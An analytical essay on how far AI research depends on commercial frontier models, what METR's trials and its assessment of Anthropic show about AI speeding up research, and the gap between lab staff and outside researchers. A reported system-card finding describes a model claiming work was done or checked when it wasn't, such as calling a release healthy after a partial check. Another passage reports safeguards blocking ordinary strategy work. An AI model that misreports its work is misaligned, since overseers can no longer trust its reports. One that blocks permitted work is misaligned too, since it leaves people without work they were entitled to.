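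Dong and colleagues did not record what each paper used a model for, but a paper's dependence on a particular model varies greatly with the use. A study of GPT-4's biases has to use GPT-4, whereas an open-weight model might work just as well for labeling 10,000 sentences. Baselines fall somewhere in between, because researchers may include a closed model mainly to satisfy reviewers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) observes that papers often don't document the choice between a closed and an open model, so a reader usually can't tell whether the researchers needed the closed one or used it because they already had an account.

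The audit also misses most of the use recorded in the logs. A paper may not mention a coding agent that wrote every script for an experiment.

Much of this research might not need closed models. Among the 20 countries and regions that publish most, the share of papers using a closed model was lowest in France, at 25%, compared with about 56% in the United States. Only four of the 20 used closed models more than open ones. French researchers may work on different problems or have other reasons to avoid American companies, but they evidently publish a lot of language research without closed models. The open-weight models in the archive are mostly small, with a median of 8 billion parameters. Models of that size are useful to experiment on, but they wouldn't replace the best coding agents.

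### Using several providers

OpenAI's models appear in 95% of the papers that use a closed model, Google's in 23%, and Anthropic's in 16%. The three providers' counts add up to 7,220 more than the number of papers, so between 19% and 35% of the papers used models from more than one of them. At least 65% used only one provider, nearly always OpenAI.

Of the social scientists in Anthropic's survey who used a coding agent, 86% used Claude Code and 31% used OpenAI's Codex, so at least 17% used both. Anthropic recruited respondents by offering them Claude accounts, which probably inflates its share. Yet Anthropic's models appear in only a sixth of the papers that use closed models. This is surely partly because the papers go back to 2023, when OpenAI had far fewer rivals, and because researchers tend to pick the model that earlier papers used.

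Programmers, at least, seem willing to try several tools. *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025) surveyed 131 software professionals, many of them data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The most common tools were ChatGPT, which 87.8% had used, GitHub Copilot (57.3%), Google's Gemini or its predecessor Bard (40.5%) and Claude (29.0%). That averages more than two tools per person, though someone who has tried a tool may not keep it as a backup.

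Preferences have also changed quickly. In an earlier survey by the publisher Wiley, reported by The Decoder, 81% of the researchers who used AI used ChatGPT, while only about a third of respondents had heard of rivals such as Gemini. That result is only loosely comparable with Claude Code's later lead, because the Wiley respondents were using chatbots and came from many fields. But Google also lost more than half its share of business spending in a year, by Menlo's figures, and together these changes suggest that customers are not firmly tied to one company.

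Researchers can switch coding agents fairly easily, because the code, data and results stay on their own machines and another agent can pick up the project by reading the same files. They lose some familiarity with the tool and perhaps some quality. Swapping a model inside an experiment is harder. If one model has graded the first half of a set of answers, a different model may grade the second half more strictly, and the researcher would have to start again. Researchers may therefore use models more for writing code than for running experiments, yet probably depend less on any one provider when writing code.

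A researcher who switches from ChatGPT to Claude no longer depends on OpenAI, but still depends on one of the three leading companies. Whether researchers could do without all three depends on how good the alternatives are. Patrick Wu argues in *Computational Social Scientists Need to Care About the Competitiveness* that the market for models looks fairly competitive for now, with open and closed models close together on a public leaderboard. But Wu also argues that when only a few firms make the best models, researchers have little power to demand that a firm keep an old version available or give longer notice before retiring it, and that firms with fewer competitors could raise prices quickly.

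### Why switching is hard to observe

Outages, price rises and withdrawals are natural experiments on how much researchers depend on commercial models. An outage of a few hours reveals little, because researchers can usually wait for it to end. A withdrawal that lasts for weeks, such as the suspension of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, forces them to find a replacement or stop. A study of such a withdrawal would need to follow the same researchers before, during and after it, and record both which models they used and how much work they finished.

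A single provider can't tell from its logs why someone stopped using its models. Anthropic, for example, can't distinguish a user who has left Claude for Codex from one who has given up on AI or gone on holiday. Services such as OpenRouter can see when customers switch between companies' models, but they don't usually know which customers are AI researchers.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data on how people actually use AI models. Researchers elsewhere can use the companies' published analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, or public datasets, which skew towards casual use. In a pilot run by Anthropic, three outside groups designed studies of its usage data, but the company collected the data for them.

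The most obvious missing evidence is a survey of a representative sample of AI researchers, inside and outside the large companies. It would ask which models they use for which tasks, how long those tasks would take with the next best model or with none, and what they did the last time their usual model was unavailable. The answers would still be self-reports, and people often misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. Someone who has relied on an agent for a year may have forgotten how slow the work used to be.

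Current use is also harder to interpret because providers are giving a lot of it away. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), announced in August, offers 10,000 scientists a standard subscription free for a year, or one with five times the usage limits for $15 a month. Google's *Gemini for Science* offers another 10,000 free access to the highest usage tier in Antigravity, Google's platform for agents. A scientist who uses a free tool every day may value it at a few dollars or at several thousand. Anthropic will have a better idea of how much its 10,000 scientists value the tool when the free year ends and they have to decide whether to pay.

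## How much the best models speed up AI research

Model access can constrain AI research only if strong models speed that research up substantially. Much of the evidence for a large speed-up concerns writing code, which is only part of a researcher's work.

### Faster coding and faster research

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of which goes on coding, and AI makes the coding five times faster. The five weeks of coding shrink to one, but the reading, planning and waiting for results still take five. The project now takes six weeks, so the whole is only 1.67 times faster. In general, if coding is a share $p$ of the work and becomes $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

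$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a research project takes ten weeks and five of them are spent on coding, the project would still take five weeks even if the coding took no time, so faster coding could at most double its speed. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

The formula assumes people do the same work as before, only sooner, but in practice they also do different work. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes a researcher at Anthropic who said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. If some of those extra ideas are good, the formula understates the benefit.

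Counting code, by contrast, can overstate the speedup. Kwa, writing on LessWrong in a personal capacity, tries to work out what an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic means for its researchers' output. One commenter points out that if people spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still required as much of that work, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that people are writing a lot of code they would not have bothered with before, or that AI is also doing much of the other work. Another example in the discussion is a team that tests many more product ideas but finds about as many good ones as before. Its code output would rise sharply while its useful output hardly changed.

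### METR's trials

A randomised trial avoids these problems by measuring how long whole tasks take. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on codebases they knew well. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers expected AI to make them faster, as Fortune reported, but they took about 20% longer when they used it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

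This result is now mostly of historical interest. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, and a developer who knows a codebase well has less to gain from help with it. According to Anthropic's account of its own research, chatbots produced short snippets of code in the years up to 2025, while today's agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

The trial already had a selection problem. One participant admits in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* to holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects, which AI might have helped with more, because they were hard to define for the study.

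The problem got much worse in the follow-up, which METR started in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger pool of developers. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR also cut the pay, which probably made recruitment harder.

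For example, if AI doubles a developer's speed on half the work and makes the other half 1.1 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.42 times. If the developer withholds all the tasks in the first half from the trial, it will measure a speed-up of only 1.1 times. METR thinks its estimate is probably too low for this reason, and describes the data as an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. The refusals are some evidence of a large benefit, though people can also refuse to give up a tool because it makes work more pleasant.

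METR then surveyed technical workers, which is easier but relies on people's own estimates. It asked separately about speed and value, where value meant what the workers, their team or their managers would find useful. They estimated a gain of about 3 times in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times in value. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were never a priority. For example, a researcher who now makes 20 plots instead of two is plotting much faster, but the paper may need only two.

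None of this evidence comes from researchers at a frontier laboratory using its newest models, and neither do the time savings reported by scientists, which imply a speed-up of about 1.16 times. The best evidence on those researchers comes from one company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They accepted no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. They studied records of unreleased models but did not try the models.

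Their main conclusion was that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. Brinsa notes that most of the team, but not all, held this view.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which uses the company's internal benchmark results. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

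The measured speed-up also depends on the date chosen for the change in trend. Anthropic analysed the same index for Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Growth was 1.86 times faster after the change if the change was dated to the release of its Opus 4.5 model, and 4.28 times faster if it was dated to Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview.

METR judged that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though this estimate is subjective and METR thinks other factors contributed a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping people.

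METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld the information because publishing it could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

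METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose when a finding depended on redacted information. This makes the report much more credible than a company's own announcement, but anyone who relies on the 80% figure is mostly trusting METR's judgment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

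### Why the figures differ so much

In October 2026, according to Brinsa, Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is still six times METR's figure for the company's progress, and the measures in this section differ from one another almost as much:

| What it measures | Who | Result |
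|---|---|---|
| Time to finish a task, randomised | 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | about 20% longer with AI |
| The same, in the follow-up | 57 developers, from August 2025 | 4% to 18% less time with AI |
| Value of work, self-reported | Technical workers, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Speed of work, self-reported | Technical workers, 2026 | about 3 times |
| Speed of own work, staff poll | Anthropic, October 2026 | about 12 times |
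| Growth in benchmark scores | Anthropic, since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

A company's progress depends on several inputs, so its researchers can speed up much more than its overall progress does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to speed up for progress to double. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

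AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

Better algorithms in turn need both labour and compute for experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the final estimate to about 10. That is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the match means little because the calculation squares an uncertain number, so a modest error in that number becomes a large error in the result.

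It also assumes that labour can substitute fairly well for compute. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and experimental compute were fixed, extra labour could at most double research output. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the result rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks. Davidson adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, and that the finding provides little evidence about algorithms that only work at larger scales.

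But experimental compute may not have been fixed. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. METR's finding about training compute does not exclude this, because experiments use compute too. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling both would double progress, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

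If Tadepalli is right, an outside group that got Anthropic's models without its compute would see much less than half of the extra progress METR attributes to the company's last year, unless the group already had spare compute. The models would still be useful, but METR's doubling would be a poor estimate of what outsiders lose by not having them.

A different objection is that Anthropic was late to an improvement OpenAI had already made. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once,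 and nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up because agents were too weak at the time.

METR's results partly support this objection. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first reason is close to nostalgebraist's explanation. But late adoption of reasoning training explains the start of the acceleration better than its continuation a year later. METR also had evidence on that question that outsiders cannot see.

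AI is probably now speeding up research at Anthropic substantially. It is much less clear whether AI accounts for most of the doubling.

### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic has to estimate how much its progress has accelerated because its safety policy sets a threshold for acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

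In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, reported no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI. Anthropic also judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Some of the evidence came from 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In one case, while monitoring a software release, it reported that the release was healthy after checking for only one type of error, while tens of thousands of errors accumulated under other names. Catching such mistakes takes up part of the time the model saves.

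The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

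Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, again found no sustained doubling. It interpreted the jump in scores at Mythos Preview as a one-time event that raised the trend without making it steeper. Unreleased models later made that interpretation less plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could still fit a single jump, but that the internal models show continued acceleration. The September card also warns that Anthropic's indicators lag, so the company would struggle to detect a very recent change.

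By 2 November, Anthropic had warned in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra, who read the same policy alongside METR's report, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress.

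The company's position changed a lot in five months, but its evidence changed less. Most of its estimates were close enough to 2 that small differences in method could put them on either side. There are also incentives in both directions. A company about to sell shares may want to look as if it is accelerating, while one with a safety policy tied to a doubling has a reason to find a speedup slightly below 2.

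Outside review has improved the evidence. Anthropic's February assessment relied heavily on a survey of only 16 staff. METR (2026) objected in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its size, its framing and because people generally find it hard to judge their own speed-up. The November assessment had much better data, but it covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google may be speeding up by more or less.

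### Measurable goals and research judgment

Benchmarks tend to use tasks with a clear score, and today's models are particularly good at those. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR tested it on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on Sunlight, which requires open-ended research and a written report, and on a test of conceptual arguments.

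Work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, shows a similar difference. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

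This is strong evidence that AI can do valuable research when the goal is measurable. An agent can try a method, check the score and try again many more times than a person would. But someone had already chosen the ten failures to work on and how to measure them. The models were also small, so the agents could run many experiments with little compute, which would not be possible at frontier scale.

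Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models and found that two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

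With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials. The best model's 60% is therefore at the edge of the range expected from chance, and the lower scores in November don't show that newer models have worse judgment. Together, the two results suggest that a lot of general progress since August has not visibly improved this skill. The experts' labels are also opinions, and a proposal they dislike may turn out well. Tracking which proposals succeed would be a better test, but it would take much longer.

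If models speed up experiments without helping much to choose among them, choosing will take up a growing share of a researcher's time. Suppose one week of the earlier ten-week project goes on deciding what to do and interpreting the results. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks, an overall speed-up of about 5, and the researcher's own work takes up more than half of that time. A model that did the other work ten times faster again, but had no better judgment, would raise the speed-up only to about 9.

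Under these conditions, researchers with good judgment would gain a lot from strong models wherever they work, but each newer model would help them less than the one before.

### What the newest model adds

Outsiders who lack the newest model usually have the one before it, so their disadvantage depends on how much faster research goes with the newest model than with its predecessor. A model can make research five times faster than it would be without AI but only slightly faster than with the previous model.

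Anthropic's September system card gives AECI scores of 159.46 for Mythos 5 (released in June), 160.73 for Opus 5 and 161.98 for Mythos 5.1. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 alone runs from 158 to 169. The following table converts the scores into rough estimates, using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about a 9% gain in research labour per index point. The last column uses a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights and holds compute constant.

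| Change of model | AECI points gained | Gain in research labour | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 1.25 | 11% | 6% |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 2.5 | 24% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | about 8 | 99% | 41% |

The 9% is a rough figure based on staff reports, and the scores for the older pair were read from a chart. The table is useful mainly for showing how much upgrades differ. Most research groups would hardly notice the gain from a typical upgrade among the other things that affect their output, but an occasional jump is large enough to matter a great deal.

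Tests on real work fit the smaller figures. In Anthropic's CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 and somewhat better than Mythos 5. In an earlier run, Mythos 5 scored somewhat worse than the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in the card that, in daily use, Mythos 5.1 seemed somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this sort of work, "though not dramatically so". Being one model behind may therefore be only a small disadvantage for this work.

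These comparisons may miss something, for two reasons. First, scores on many benchmarks are now close to the maximum, which compresses the differences between the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Second, a model might cross a threshold that an average conceals. If the old model fails at the last step of a long experiment and the new one doesn't, a researcher can leave the new one running overnight but has to supervise the old one.

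A newer model can also help by being cheaper. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matches or exceeds Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task. A group with a fixed budget could therefore have its agents do roughly twice as many tasks, which may be worth more than a point or two on the index. A well-funded laboratory would benefit less, unless it was short of compute for running its agents.

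By the same 9% rule, a model 10 index points behind would provide 2.4 times less research labour and, with equal compute, lead to about a third less output. Being one release behind is therefore a nuisance for most researchers, but being several behind is a serious disadvantage, especially in work that needs little compute.

A randomised trial could measure the difference directly. Researchers would do each task with either the newest model or its predecessor, chosen at random. This should be easier to run than METR's last trial, because nobody would have to work without AI.

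## The gap between laboratory staff and outside researchers

Outside researchers can be a release or more behind even if they buy the newest model on sale, because a laboratory's staff may already be using a better one. The access gap is the difference between the models that laboratory staff can use and those that researchers elsewhere can use. The LessWrong post on model access for third parties, from late June 2026, lists five causes, starting with the one its author expected to be most severe. A laboratory may never release its best model, or may release it long after its own staff start using it. It may add safeguards that block some of the work outsiders want to do. The model may cost too much or come with tight usage limits. Finally, staff may have a version better tuned to their work.

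The author was mostly worried about people who work on AI safety outside the laboratories, but the same causes affect anyone else who does AI research with commercial models.

### Models that stay inside

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access for defensive security work to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Google, one of Anthropic's closest competitors, was also a launch partner, so it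 had some access to the model while university AI groups had none.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It also reports the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which Anthropic chose for the damage that an attack on their code could do. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. An AI research group can't meet that standard, however good its security is. The LessWrong author had expected weak security to be the main thing keeping outsiders from the best models, and concedes that Glasswing proved this wrong.

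Anthropic had a good reason for the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought it sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare. But a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities is also good at programming in general, so restricting it to stop attackers also kept a better coding agent from AI researchers.

OpenAI's results in mathematics are a better guide to what researchers lose. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, in 372 groups of related results. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking compute on average. Even if that average excludes failures, and each failure used as much compute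 as a success, the total is about 32 hours per group of results. Many mathematicians could probably have paid for that, but they could not use the model at any price, so lack of access was almost the only thing stopping them.

OpenAI had helped to assemble an independent advisory group of mathematicians, AGMAI, which collected more than 600 replies from the field on how laboratories should publish such results. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models altogether. The group warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI went ahead anyway, and *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes its defence that evaluating internal models on mathematics and science helps it develop tools for those fields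 sooner.

AGMAI's request would narrow the gap by stopping everyone from using the best model for mathematics, which seems like a bad way to narrow it if the proofs are worth having. Giving mathematicians access to the model would also narrow the gap. Capucci (2026), a mathematician who welcomed the advice, thought AGMAI would also prefer that laboratories give all mathematicians equitable access.

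First Proof, an earlier test made up of research-level problems, gives a rough idea of how far apart public and internal models can be. Before its first round, the organisers found that the best public models could prove only two of the ten lemmas, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. OpenAI's internal model probably proved at least five, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports. OpenAI's researchers sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify an argument, so some of the difference may come from this prompting rather than a better model.

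Other unreleased models have produced notable mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that one disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem, in May. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), an unreleased Claude model greatly improved on decades-old results about the Riemann hypothesis.

An unreleased model gives an unusually large advantage in mathematics, because the work needs little compute and a computer can check many of the proofs. The advantage would be smaller in work that depends on large experiments. But secrecy may leave outside researchers worse off in AI than in mathematics. OpenAI published its proofs, so anyone can use the results without access to the model. A laboratory whose internal model finds a better way to train models has a commercial reason to keep the method secret, and Anthropic has already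 withheld evidence about its own research speed because publication could help other developers.

### Release lags

Most frontier models eventually reach customers. The release lag is the time between a model's first use inside a laboratory and its release to others. Outsiders rarely know when internal use began, so they can usually calculate only a minimum length for the lag.

Outside researchers had a short wait for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at least as measured from its announcement on 28 October 2026. Google first gave the model to a selected group of cyber defenders. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google opened it on 10 November to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to its most expensive plan. For those 13 days, most researchers could not use the model that ranked first on an index run by the testing company Artificial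 Analysis. It scored 59, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57, according to The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings* (2026). With rivals only a point or two behind, few researchers would have noticed much difference in their work.

The lag with Mythos Preview was much longer. Many Glasswing partners had already used the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it in April. The public first got a model of similar strength when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement and perhaps three months after the first use.

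Whether three months is a long time depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose capability doubles every $d$ months and outsiders get each model $m$ months after insiders do. The insiders' model is then better by a factor of

$$G = 2^{m/d}$$

If capability doubles every four months, a three-month lag means that laboratory staff have a model 1.7 times as capable as the one outsiders can use. If capability doubles every two months, the same lag makes it 2.8 times as capable, because halving the doubling time squares the ratio. To keep the ratio at 1.7, the laboratory would have to cut the lag to six weeks.

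| Release lag | Capability doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |

The most useful unit of capability for this formula is the amount of research labour a model provides. By the rough 9% rule from Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos 5.1 provided 24% more than Mythos 5, which came out nearly three months earlier. At that rate, research labour doubles about every nine months, and a three-month lag would reduce outsiders' research labour by about a fifth. Their output would fall by less, because it also depends on compute.

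Progress inside the laboratories may already be faster than that, if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's internal models are still accelerating. Faster progress also doesn't automatically shorten the release lag. If a laboratory holds a model back so that hospitals and power companies can fix their software, it has to wait for people to test and install the fixes, and they won't necessarily work faster because the next model is coming sooner.

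### A forecast of the gap

The LessWrong author also used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much a lag might slow outsiders' research in a few years. The table shows how many times faster software research would go with the models available to each group. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Date | Insiders | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind | Insiders' advantage with a three-month lag |
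|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | 2 times? | 1.5 times? | 1.4 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times | 9 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times | 20 times |

The 2.8 is for AI that can automate coding, the 84 is for AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the 1,700 is for superintelligence. The question marks are the author's. The author expected the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders would concentrate on work that AI speeds up less than software research.

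There are further reasons not to take the larger numbers literally. Insiders' speed-up would have to double every three weeks to go from 84 to 1,700 in three months, and nobody has observed research under anything like those conditions. The figures presumably also assume a company with a lot of compute, so a small research group would not become 84 times faster just by getting the same model.

The large speed-ups, if they come, could come earlier than the table shows. In the "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

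The first row seems the most relevant to current research. As long as people still do an important part of the work, a three-month lag sets outsiders back moderately, by roughly the amount the formula gives for a doubling time of six months. The gap becomes enormous only if AI takes over nearly all of the research, in which case the same lag could keep outsiders from contributing much. Someone who doubts that this will happen soon has much less reason to worry about release lags.

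### Safeguards, usage limits and tuning

The LessWrong author doubted that safeguards would contribute much to the gap, partly because no external safety researchers seemed to be complaining about them. Some researchers then did complain. One wrote that safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity had recently been a huge issue for their team's work on AI control, which aims to keep systems safe even if they try to misbehave. A researcher at Forethought reported that Fable blocked ordinary work on strategy documents fairly often during about five days of use. Another participant had used Fable for about two million tokens of work on the internals of small models without trouble. The effect seems to depend a lot on the topic and sometimes on luck.

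Developers can also add safeguards to a model instead of withholding it. Anthropic could sell Mythos 5 to the public, under the name Fable 5, because the added safeguards blocked the most dangerous uses. This removed most of the gap for researchers whose work the safeguards don't affect. It helped much less with the kinds of AI development that Anthropic also restricted in Fable 5.

Cost and usage limits can keep researchers from using a commercially available model. Keverenge reports daily limits on Carbon in Google Search, and no date for its arrival on cheaper plans. Leicht argues that such limits will persist because running a frontier model takes a lot of scarce computing capacity. Software companies can add customers at almost no cost, but AI companies need more chips to serve them. Greater efficiency may make the abilities of Mythos Preview very cheap next year, but it doesn't solve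 the problem at the frontier, because by then insiders will have a successor that needs more compute.

The LessWrong author was not very worried about cost. If laboratories sold their best internal models without a markup, philanthropists could probably pay for outside safety work, even if it cost billions of dollars. They could also invest in compute now, so that their wealth rises with its price. This may work for safety organisations with rich donors, but it would do little for a machine learning doctoral student whose department has no budget for AI tools.

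Laboratory staff can tune a model by training it further on their own tasks or building better software around it. The author didn't expect this to give insiders much of an advantage, because a laboratory would already have tuned its internal model well for coding and research, and those skills should carry over to outsiders' work. That seems right for general programming, but less clear for work inside a company's own codebase, where staff could train a model on years of internal experiments. An outsider with the same model would not get that benefit, but would also have no use for much of it.

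One commenter's example suggests that outsiders need the finished model more than the freedom to tune it. The commenter recalled that OpenAI used to give the base version of GPT-4, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, to outsiders who asked for it, but that most weren't interested because it was so much less useful than the finished model.

### Commercial pressure to release

The most obvious objection to this worry is that laboratories need revenue. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales and risks losing customers to a rival. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked how AI companies could keep growing exponentially without selling better models. Events have mostly supported this objection. In June, the post's author thought it plausible that Mythos-level models would be the last generation to reach the public, but Google put Carbon on general sale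 in November, and Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models that month.

Replies to that comment described several ways a company could grow without selling its best model. It could keep improving smaller models, partly by distilling a larger one that it never sells. Customers would see steady progress and falling prices while staff had a better model. Investors could watch private demonstrations, or a government could pay for the work.

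Competition may also put little pressure on companies to release their best models quickly. To keep its customers, a company has to match the models its rivals sell, not the ones they use internally. If every leading company keeps its best model for its own staff for three months, none of them loses customers. A company that released its model sooner would gain sales for a while, but it would also let competitors use its best research tool. The more the tool speeds up research, the more each company gains from waiting.

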